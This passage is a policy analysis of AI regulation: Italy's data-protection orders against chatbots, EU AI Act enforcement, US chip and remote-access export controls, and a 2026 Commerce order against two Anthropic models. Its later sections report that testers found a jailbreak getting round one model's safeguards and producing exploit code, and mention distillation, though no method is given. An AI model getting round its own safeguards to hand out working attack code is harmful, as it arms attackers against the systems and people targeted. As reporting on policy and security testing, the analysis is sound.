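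The GDPR applied because people in Italy were still using DeepSeek's website, even though its app was no longer in Italian app stores. The Garante also objected that the companies had not cooperated and had published their privacy policy only in English, according to datenschutz notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*. The block was still in force in March 2026.

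In October 2025 the Garante blocked Clothoff, a service that makes fake nude images from photographs of real people. In January 2026 it warned people that using Grok, ChatGPT or similar tools to make such images could break privacy law, according to Key4biz's *Deepfake*. It was already working with the Irish authority on X, which offers Grok and has its main European base in Ireland.

In July 2026 the Garante fined the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented or imitated characters, €158,000. The company had no office in the EU, but it had offered the service in Italian since April 2024, according to Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children*. Its privacy notice stayed in English for more than a year after that. The Garante gave the company 120 days to improve its age checks, make minors' profiles private by default and stop blocked minors from opening new accounts, according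 to Il Post's *Il Garante della privacy ha multato il chatbot Character.AI* (2026).

### Enforcement or licensing

These orders can be read as ordinary enforcement. Banks, hospitals and shops all have to obey the GDPR, and exempting chatbots would be strange. The Cross-Border Data Forum article was skeptical about the size of OpenAI's fine but judged the violations hard to dispute. It also credited the 2023 block with real improvements, since OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, age checks and a way to opt out of training within weeks.

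The other reading is that the Garante used privacy law as a licensing system. OpenAI had launched without asking anyone, but after the block it could return only on the Garante's terms. The Garante set those terms before it had finished investigating whether OpenAI had broken the law. Its mandate also gave it little reason to weigh what users would lose.

Other authorities with the same mandate enforced the same law differently. Those in Spain, Poland and France investigated ChatGPT without blocking it. In 2024 Ireland's authority persuaded Meta to delay training models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts for nearly a year. It also went to court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop. So the mandate alone can't explain Italy's blocks, and the choices of the Garante's leaders must have mattered.

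The first reading fits most of the evidence. The purpose of the GDPR fully explains the DeepSeek order and most of the conditions for ChatGPT. The Clothoff order fits too, since a photograph of a real person is personal data. The clearest scope drift is in child protection. In 2023, two of the nine conditions concerned age checks, but by July 2026 Garante Privacy (2026) listed age verification among its established activities, next to fighting aggressive telemarketing. In the Character.AI case, the Garante was deciding how a chatbot service should treat children.

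### Who enforces the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for AI directly. It required each member state to name an authority to check that AI products follow the rules by August 2, 2025. Governments could choose any kind of public body, according to Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act*, and most chose existing ones. By June 17, 2026, only nine of the 27 had named all the authorities they needed, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the appointments. Its list shows who leads, or is expected to lead, in each country:

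| Main job of the lead authority | Already appointed | Proposed or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms and communications | Cyprus, Finland, Lithuania, Slovenia | Austria, Belgium, Czech Republic, Germany, Portugal, Romania, Sweden |
| Data protection | None | Luxembourg; Netherlands (shared with a digital infrastructure inspectorate) |
| Ministry or digital agency | Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Malta | Slovakia |
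| Cybersecurity | Italy | None |
| Consumer protection | None | France, Latvia |
| AI | Spain | Poland |
| Not yet known | | Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Telecoms regulators lead or are expected to lead in 11 countries. Data-protection authorities do so in at most two and have smaller roles elsewhere, including in Denmark and Malta. Italy's parliament gave the lead to the national cybersecurity agency, although the Garante had more experience with chatbots.

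The full number of enforcers is much larger. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counted 41 such authorities in 30 European countries. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, included every product-safety body that governments had reported, including Greece's recycling agency.

Two provisions make it harder for a national authority to repeat Italy's block under the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and products that a company builds on its own model, so it is mainly responsible for ChatGPT. If a national authority restricts a different AI system, the Commission or another country's authority can object, and the Commission then decides whether the restriction is justified.

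Neither provision limits what a data-protection authority does under the GDPR. The one-stop shop gives a company with an EU base some protection, except in emergencies. A company without an EU base, such as DeepSeek, can face a separate block in every member state.

Legislators have since dealt directly with one of the problems that the Garante had tackled through privacy law, when it blocked Clothoff. Fourteen months after that block, on December 2, 2026, an AI Act ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect, as Sky TG24's *Deepfake sessuali e AI* (2026) reported. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban and can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

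## US export controls on AI chips and rented computing power, 2022 to 2026

Unlike the Garante, which applied a general privacy law to chatbots, BIS writes its own rules for AI chips. It has changed them almost every year since 2022 and given reasons each time, so an outsider can compare each version with the purpose BIS originally stated.

### The purpose stated in 2022

In October 2022 BIS began to require a license to export the most advanced AI chips to China. It was concerned that such chips, and the machines for making them, would help China modernize its armed forces, develop weapons of mass destruction and abuse human rights (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, Federal Register, 2022).

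The rule also covered civilian buyers. BIS pointed to China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the state puts civilian technology to military use. If the army can get whatever a Chinese company has, refusing only military buyers achieves little. This reasoning explains why an online retailer in Hangzhou can't freely buy the chips, but it would also justify refusing China almost anything useful, so it is a loose standard for judging later rules.

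Keeping America's commercial lead was not one of BIS's reasons for the rule, though other people gave it as one. Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) valued export controls for preserving "technological, economic, and national-security advantages". Feith had been a technology official on the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy.

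### Closing loopholes in 2023 and 2024

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed versions with slower connections and sold them to China without licenses. *Where the Chips Fall*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that BIS had relied too much on connection speed and underestimated what a company could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

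In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. It also required licenses for exports to dozens more countries and to companies based in China that bought chips through branches elsewhere. BIS said the changes closed loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023).

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended the controls to more foreign-made products and to the fast memory that AI chips need. BIS also added 140 companies to the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* found these steps broadly consistent with the earlier aims.

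Most of these additions were not scope drift, because the original reason for the controls also covered them. A chip with slower connections to other chips, for example, could train a model for the Chinese army nearly as well as the chip it replaced. Any threshold encourages manufacturers to design a chip just below it, which gives officials a reason to lower the threshold, so a rule can expand every year without changing its purpose.

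### The worldwide framework of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license for advanced chips going to any country. It largely exempted 18 close allies and limited how many chips most other countries could receive. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) described the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted safety and security conditions.

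The AI Diffusion Rule set limits on chip exports to countries such as Switzerland and Poland. The risk that a few buyers there might pass chips on to China justifies some checks, but not a limit on the whole country. Officials could also point to the real risk that thieves might steal a powerful model from a badly guarded data center anywhere. But the rule also gave the United States influence over where other countries built AI and under what conditions, a purpose BIS had not claimed in 2022. Of all the chip rules that BIS adopted to tighten control, this one came closest to scope drift.

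On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The new administration was facing protests from industry and allied governments. BIS formally removed the rule 18 months later, and in the meantime companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. In May 2026, BIS had to explain that companies based in China still needed a license for chips delivered to them in other countries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

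### Controls in the trade talks with China

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the 2023 rule. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the decision to a deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets. Officials also restricted chip-design software in May and lifted those restrictions in early July after a trade agreement.

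In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by organizations on the list. Less than two months later, after President Trump and China's president Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused the extension. As part of the truce, China suspended new limits on its rare earth exports.

A subsidiary that posed a security threat in September presumably still posed one in November. The best defense of the exchange is that rare-earth magnets go into missiles and fighter jets, and ECRA lists strengthening the defense industrial base among its purposes. Officials may therefore have been giving up one security measure to gain another. But officials who expect to exchange a control for something later have a reason to adopt it even when it does little for security.

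### Payments for permission to sell

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licenses. Trump said he had first asked Nvidia for 20%.

ECRA forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration could argue that the companies agreed to pay, but this argument is weak because a company that needs a license is hardly free to refuse. It could also argue that a share of sales isn't a fee for handling an application, but this depends on reading the fee ban narrowly.

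The payments also don't serve the controls' original purpose, since a chip is equally useful to the Chinese army whether or not the US government gets 15% of the price. This first payment arrangement is the clearest change of purpose in the chip controls. Trump defended it openly, which makes it look more like scope drift than plain misuse. It seems to have raised little money, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

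In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government received 25%. The next month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the usual refusal of such sales with case-by-case review. The Federal Register lists the conditions:

- sales to China must not reduce the supply of chips to American customers;
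- China may receive no more than half as many of a given chip as American customers do;
- the buyer must check its customers and prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely;
- the chips must be tested in the United States before export.

A company in Taiwan makes these chips, so the testing condition brings them through American customs on their way to China. Trump put a 25% tariff on such imports that same month. This let the government collect its share without formally charging a license fee or taxing an export. Testing can show whether a chip stays within the permitted performance, but a laboratory in Taiwan could presumably do that too.

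By May 2026 Commerce had approved sales to China of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, though none had shipped. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while newer chips stayed off limits. This policy is coherent but hard to reconcile with the reasoning of 2022, which treated any advanced chip in China as a possible help to the army. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) noted that Congress was considering limits on China's remote use of chips in the same month that BIS reopened sales, which sent "mixed signals" about US goals.

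### Two attempts to use older powers

Commerce had also tried to collect information about AI under powers created for other reasons. In January 2021, Trump ordered the department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, because foreign hackers had been renting American servers, launching attacks from them and moving on before investigators could trace them. In October 2023, Biden's executive order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce put both duties into a proposed rule in January 2024.

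The identity checks fit the anti-hacking purpose, as long as hackers couldn't easily use false names. The AI reports fit less well because the legal basis was a national emergency over hacking, so Commerce had to treat the training of AI models as a hacking problem. A model that could help design a nerve agent would not have had to be reported unless it could also help with cyberattacks.

The second attempt relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to secure military supplies. The act lets the government collect information from industry, and BIS had used it for occasional surveys, such as one of the space industry in 2014. In September 2024, BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and from owners of very large computing clusters. The reports would have covered safety tests and protection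 against theft.

BIS argued that the military needed to know whether American companies could supply safe and reliable AI. BIS could answer that question with a survey, but regular reports on safety tests are closer to supervision, which is a different use of the power. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before BIS had finalized either proposal.

### BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing

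In 2009 a company asked BIS whether renting out computing power over a network was an export. BIS answered that it was not, because the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In 2011 BIS advised that a cloud company did not need deemed-export licenses merely because foreign employees maintained the computers that held its customers' data. A 2014 opinion took a similar approach to software that customers used on a provider's computers.

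The chip rules made this advice much more important. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where Chinese companies could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy, became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of the chips probably also reached China illegally.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring rented computing power under export controls, by 369 votes to 22 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). BIS supported the bill, but it had not become law by November, when BIS issued its own rule.

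### What triggers a license under the November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center outside the United States that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of TPP to covered companies. TPP, or total processing performance, is the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. Covered companies are those based in Macau or in 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, and those whose ultimate parent is based there. An exporter also counts as knowing where its chips are going and how they will be used if it is aware of a high probability of it.

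To calculate TPP, one takes the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions, doubles it, and multiplies the result by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 494.75 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers:

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96. A data center can therefore rent 757 of these chips to Chinese companies without exceeding the limit, and the 758th takes it over. National Law Review's figures for other chips follow the same method:

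| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The limit applies to all covered customers combined, so ten Chinese companies renting 76 H100s each would exceed it. The count also combines data centers that share work over a network, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting one customer's chips among several buildings.

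The rule also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight, it applies when a data center's customer is from an unrestricted country but is training a model for a Chinese company or providing a model to one. American chips stay under the rule even inside a foreign company's server, much as American parts stayed under State Department control inside French satellites.

BIS reviews applications case by case, so exceeding the limit does not mean an automatic refusal.

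### The duty to question data centers

BIS now expects an exporter supplying a data center to obtain information about the data center's checks on its own customers, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data center refuses or can't answer, the exporter is legally presumed to know about a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

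The exporter must also warn the buyer that BIS has to approve any later switch to a restricted use, according to National Law Review (2026). If a Thai data center buys chips for local hospitals and later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, it needs a license even though the chips have not moved, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Thailand.

The duty resembles the rules for banks and could lead to the same over-compliance. A data center with only a few Chinese customers may find it cheaper to drop them than to investigate who owns them. It might also turn away an Indonesian company with complicated ownership.

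### Existing data centers and recommender systems

Data centers that already provided significant computing power to covered companies before the rule have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to get a license. Otherwise they may face future export restrictions. WilmerHale pointed out that BIS did not say which ban these licenses would lift. BIS also did not define "significant" for this purpose, though it probably meant the 12,000,000 limit.

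BIS also reinterpreted a 2023 rule that requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says the rule always covered chips in a data center where a Chinese company rents more than half the computing power, and it advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) called BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". BIS's published advice and its support for a bill to restrict renting had given companies good reason to think renting was lawful. This is conversion in Mahoney and Thelen's sense, because BIS gave the 2023 wording a meaning that few exporters had seen in it.

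The only exception lets a data center provide any amount of computing power for a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else and cannot generate new content. A Chinese retailer can therefore still rent chips in Singapore to recommend products to its customers.

BIS made an exception for recommender systems, explaining that they do not pose the same threat to national security. This makes the rule fit its security purpose better, since online shopping has little to do with weapons. However, the exception also covers social media companies, and BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers the rule addresses. A recommender system that chooses what millions of people see could help spread disinformation even if it doesn't generate any.

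### How well the rule fits its purpose

The case for the rule is that a model trained on rented chips is as useful to an army as one trained on chips its developer owns. If the 2022 rule was justified, it made little sense to let Chinese companies rent the same computing power from abroad. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

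Rented computing power is easier to withdraw than an exported chip, because a data center can cut off a customer. Allowing some rentals might therefore give the United States more influence over Chinese developers than a ban that pushed them toward Chinese chips. BIS could allow such rentals because it reviewed each application.

The limit is low for a rule about the most powerful models. 758 H100s running nonstop at full speed would need about four years to perform the 10²⁶ calculations that would have triggered reporting under the 2024 proposal. The lower number is partly justified because BIS also wants to restrict running advanced models, which takes fewer chips than training them. But the January rule allows far larger sales. If the nearly 880,000 chips that Commerce had approved were each about as powerful as an H200, they would provide roughly 1,160 times the computing power that a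 foreign data center can rent to Chinese companies without a license.

The rule also does not cover data centers inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. A Chinese company may therefore be able to rent chips in Virginia that it can't rent in Malaysia. American officials can monitor a domestic data center more easily, but the rule doesn't require its owner to report anything to them. The 2024 cloud proposal would have required some checks.

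The new license requirement for chips sent to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries does not apply to buyers based in the United States, provided the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. This exemption may reflect a judgment about who is likely to smuggle chips, or it may be meant to help American cloud companies. The limit on renting to Chinese companies still applies to these buyers in those countries, which favors the first explanation. But BIS also warned that it may consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, so it is open to using trade measures to enforce a security rule.

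Since 2022, BIS has expanded its list of dangers beyond weapons to include cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. Cyber-espionage is close to the controls' original military purpose. But the theft of algorithms could harm American companies without helping China's army, so a rule meant to prevent it could also protect commercial interests.

### Whether BIS had the authority

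ECRA lets BIS control exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, but it does not clearly cover a service that uses them. WilmerHale saw the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, since it seems to regulate foreign companies that provide computing power. BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act suggests its officials thought they needed a new law. This is only moderate evidence, because agencies sometimes seek explicit authority they think they already have, to avoid lawsuits.

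BIS's best argument is that the rule regulates chips, and BIS has long controlled what foreign buyers do with American goods after delivery. Requiring a license for chips on their way to a data center fits that practice easily. The argument is weaker when a data center changes its customers, and weakest when it has served the same Chinese company for years, because the chips have not moved and their use has not changed.

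Most House members voted to restrict remote access, but the Senate had not passed the bill, so Congress had not widened the law as it had for banks.

### Who wrote it

The rule bears BIS's name, but Commerce had apparently resisted it. According to sources in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's chip sales three times while Lutnick stalled them. Four days after that report, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale took the unusual wording as a sign of the split within the government.

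The officials had also disagreed about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. Megaspeed denied critics' accusations that it had helped Chinese companies get restricted chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, but that "Commerce has the pen", according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

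Lutnick resisted a listing because it could worsen trade tensions with China, according to people cited in IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* (2026). Commerce denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about it in the White House Situation Room. Much of this comes from anonymous officials who may have wanted to blame Commerce, but Bessent made his complaint publicly.

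If these accounts are right, Commerce's trade mandate restrained the controls, as exporters had hoped when they asked in the 1990s for encryption and satellite controls to be moved to Commerce. The expansion came from the Treasury and White House staff. The Treasury may have influenced the duty to trace ownership, which resembles the one it imposed on banks in 2016. However, BIS already had its own know-your-customer guidance and had written an ownership rule for the Entity List in 2025.

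Rush Doshi, who directed China policy on the National Security Council under Biden, said the controversy over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang had driven the rule. Huang had resigned days earlier over a relationship with a businesswoman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The timing supports Doshi's account, but officials had been pressing for action long before, so the controversy more likely overcame Commerce's resistance than gave the government a new reason for the rule.

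## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models and the review of new models before release

Other departments complained in 2026 that Commerce was too slow to restrict Nvidia's chips. Commerce moved much faster on AI models, using the same export regulations to cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released them.

### The executive order of June 2

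In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, this prompted the executive order President Trump signed on June 2. The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to design a review process for new models.

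The agencies had to develop classified benchmarks to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would designate models that passed a certain threshold as "covered frontier models". Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn what the tests look for, but it also means that a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

A developer that took part could give officials a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organizations, which get the model early so that they can fix weaknesses in important systems before attackers have the same tool. The law firm Fenwick pointed out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release usually comes after the partners' early access, so the whole delay can be longer than 30 days.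 An earlier draft gave officials 90 days.

Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies to find software flaws and distribute fixes. He told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The NSA's position is more awkward because it both protects government systems and spies on foreign ones. It would see the best flaw-finding models before almost anyone else, and would have some reason to keep newly found flaws secret so it could use them to break into foreign computers.

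The section on new models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement, since the order did not invoke any statute that would allow it. Officials can't cite that section as authority for licensing, but another section preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Those include BIS's power to require export licenses, although the order gave BIS no part in reviewing models. Commerce's only role in the review is to advise, through NIST, its standards institute.

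### Launch, shutdown and return

Anthropic released both models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners who used it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic immediately needed a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick gave no reason but threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone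 and kept its other models running.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that Lutnick did not exempt Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the terms later. On June 30 Commerce lifted the license requirement for both models, and on July 1 Fable 5 returned to users worldwide.

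Published accounts differ on when access returned. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, reported that it came back on June 18 and named a different statute as the legal basis. Anthropic's dated posts contradict this, and *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, also gives June 30 as the end of the controls. Articles that describe a two-week standoff, such as Bove's, are roughly right about the time until the first exemptions, but Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

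In mid-July, S&P Global (2026) described the restriction as only partly reversed. That may refer to Mythos 5, since on June 30 Anthropic was still working out with officials which other partners could use the model, even though it no longer needed a license.

### Two accounts of the weakness

Both sides agree that outside testers found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic identified the testers as researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

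David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's side, as reported by Rozenshtein. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He described the weakness as serious enough to give users a working cyber weapon, and the export controls as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Another senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

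Anthropic responded the same evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, which had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. It also said it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. In its June 30 account, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. But it reported that every other model it tested could write the same code, including older Claude models and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company.

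If that is right, cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from Chinese intelligence. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so others could check. The government published no evidence. The administration's best argument is that, three days after launch, nobody could be sure how far the weakness went, and the model behind the safeguards, in Anthropic's own description, found and exploited flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

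The two sides also disagree on whether Anthropic refused to act. Anthropic did not mention any earlier request in its statements of June 12 and June 30. After the models were turned off, it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

### Whether a model is controlled technology

Lutnick cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyzed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence services in certain countries will get it.

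Members of Congress questioned the first provision within a week, asking in the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before officials identify a technology as emerging. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to, because is-informed letters do not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications. That is a reasonable answer for the military-intelligence provision, but it doesn't answer the members' question about how Commerce had decided that the two models were emerging technologies.

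Both provisions also apply only if the export regulations cover the models. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. A blueprint for a missile part qualifies, because a factory needs it to make the part. Lutnick did not say which item Fable 5 was necessary to develop, produce or use. Mayer Brown noted that the regulations' definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, long before anyone could have meant an AI system by it.

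The model's weights are the easiest part to treat as technology, since nobody can run the model without them. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign staff, not ordinary users. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could lock out some of the researchers who would have to fix the problem.

The regulations also exempt software that its maker has distributed widely, which Harvard Law Review considered a plausible way out for Anthropic. The exemption is awkward for Commerce because if using Fable 5 counts as receiving it, Anthropic had already given it to the public for three days, and if it doesn't, Anthropic's users never received an export. Commerce could reply that people can use software under a company's terms of service without the software being freely distributed, but this makes it harder to call their access an export.

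### Whether answering a prompt is a release

People use Fable 5 over a network and never receive the model itself. BIS had long treated this kind of software use as a service outside its rules, but Lutnick's letter required a license for it.

The regulations' treatment of ordinary software also counts against Commerce. Giving a program's source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but giving them the compiled object code is not, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct some of the source from it. A chatbot's user doesn't get even the compiled program.

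Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This can transfer some of the model's abilities, and Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of copying its models this way. But distillation takes a great many questions, which is a reason to control a few very heavy users rather than ordinary users.

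Rozenshtein also suggested that the controlled technology could be the model's answer. If Fable 5 gave someone in Russia working instructions for a cyberattack tool, those instructions could be information necessary for an item that the regulations already cover. This seems the soundest of the theories, because the user clearly receives the answer. However, it supports controlling only dangerous answers. The Harvard Law Review objected that Lutnick's letter named the models, not their outputs, and that most of those outputs did not exist yet.

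The Treasury might have acted instead of Commerce. It enforces sanctions under a law on national emergencies, and its sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But Congress has barred the use of that law against "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. The sanctions office also has nothing equivalent to an is-informed letter, which gave Commerce a faster way to act, although its claim to regulate online services was weaker than the Treasury's.

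### Why the order covered every foreigner

The military-intelligence provision names particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to people from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses he feared. Mayer Brown thought that the risk had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but that a worldwide requirement on these grounds was unprecedented.

The ordinary deemed-export rule would have allowed a narrower order, because it treats giving a British engineer in San Francisco access to controlled technology as an export to Britain, and giving a Russian engineer access as an export to Russia. Commerce could argue that spies lie about their nationality and that a Russian officer can open an account from anywhere, which is the kind of preventive reasoning Rozenshtein thought the government would need. But the same officer could pretend to be American,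 and the letter left Americans free to use both models.

Americans also lost access because the order was so broad. If Lutnick had covered only users abroad, Anthropic could probably have blocked foreign locations, as OpenAI blocked Italy in 2023, and kept serving people in the United States. But the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic couldn't identify them by location. The part of the order with the largest effect was therefore the part least connected to foreign military intelligence. It also hurt defenders, because the partners who used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws lost it for two weeks.

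### The Legion lawsuit

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington. Fable 5 was integral to its product. The company asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported, and that Fable 5's answers were protected informational materials.

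The original reason for the military-intelligence rule doesn't explain why it would cover, for example, a Canadian who works for a legal software company. But Commerce lifted the order one week after Legion sued, which left a judge little to vacate. Much the same happened in the encryption cases of the 1990s, when officials changed the rules before the courts could finish the cases.

### Who judged the risk and who set the terms

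A Democratic member of the House committee asked Kessler about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call. When she pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged to another part of the Commerce Department, its AI evaluation center, CAISI.

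So the power to restrict the models belonged to an office that had not assessed them itself, not to the office that could assess them. It is unclear whether CAISI studied the reported weakness before June 12. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested the original and improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported this fairly, Commerce's own experts did not share the view of Fable 5 that the department had acted on.

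CAISI gets about $10 million a year, while BIS had $122 million for enforcement alone and was asking Congress for $301 million. At the time of the hearing, BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, its longest pause since 2008, so it was doing less of its traditional work while it took on AI models.

Anthropic and the government settled the terms in private daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the usual language of export control. He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. He did not explain what that meant, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted.

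On June 30 Anthropic published a list of commitments. It would:

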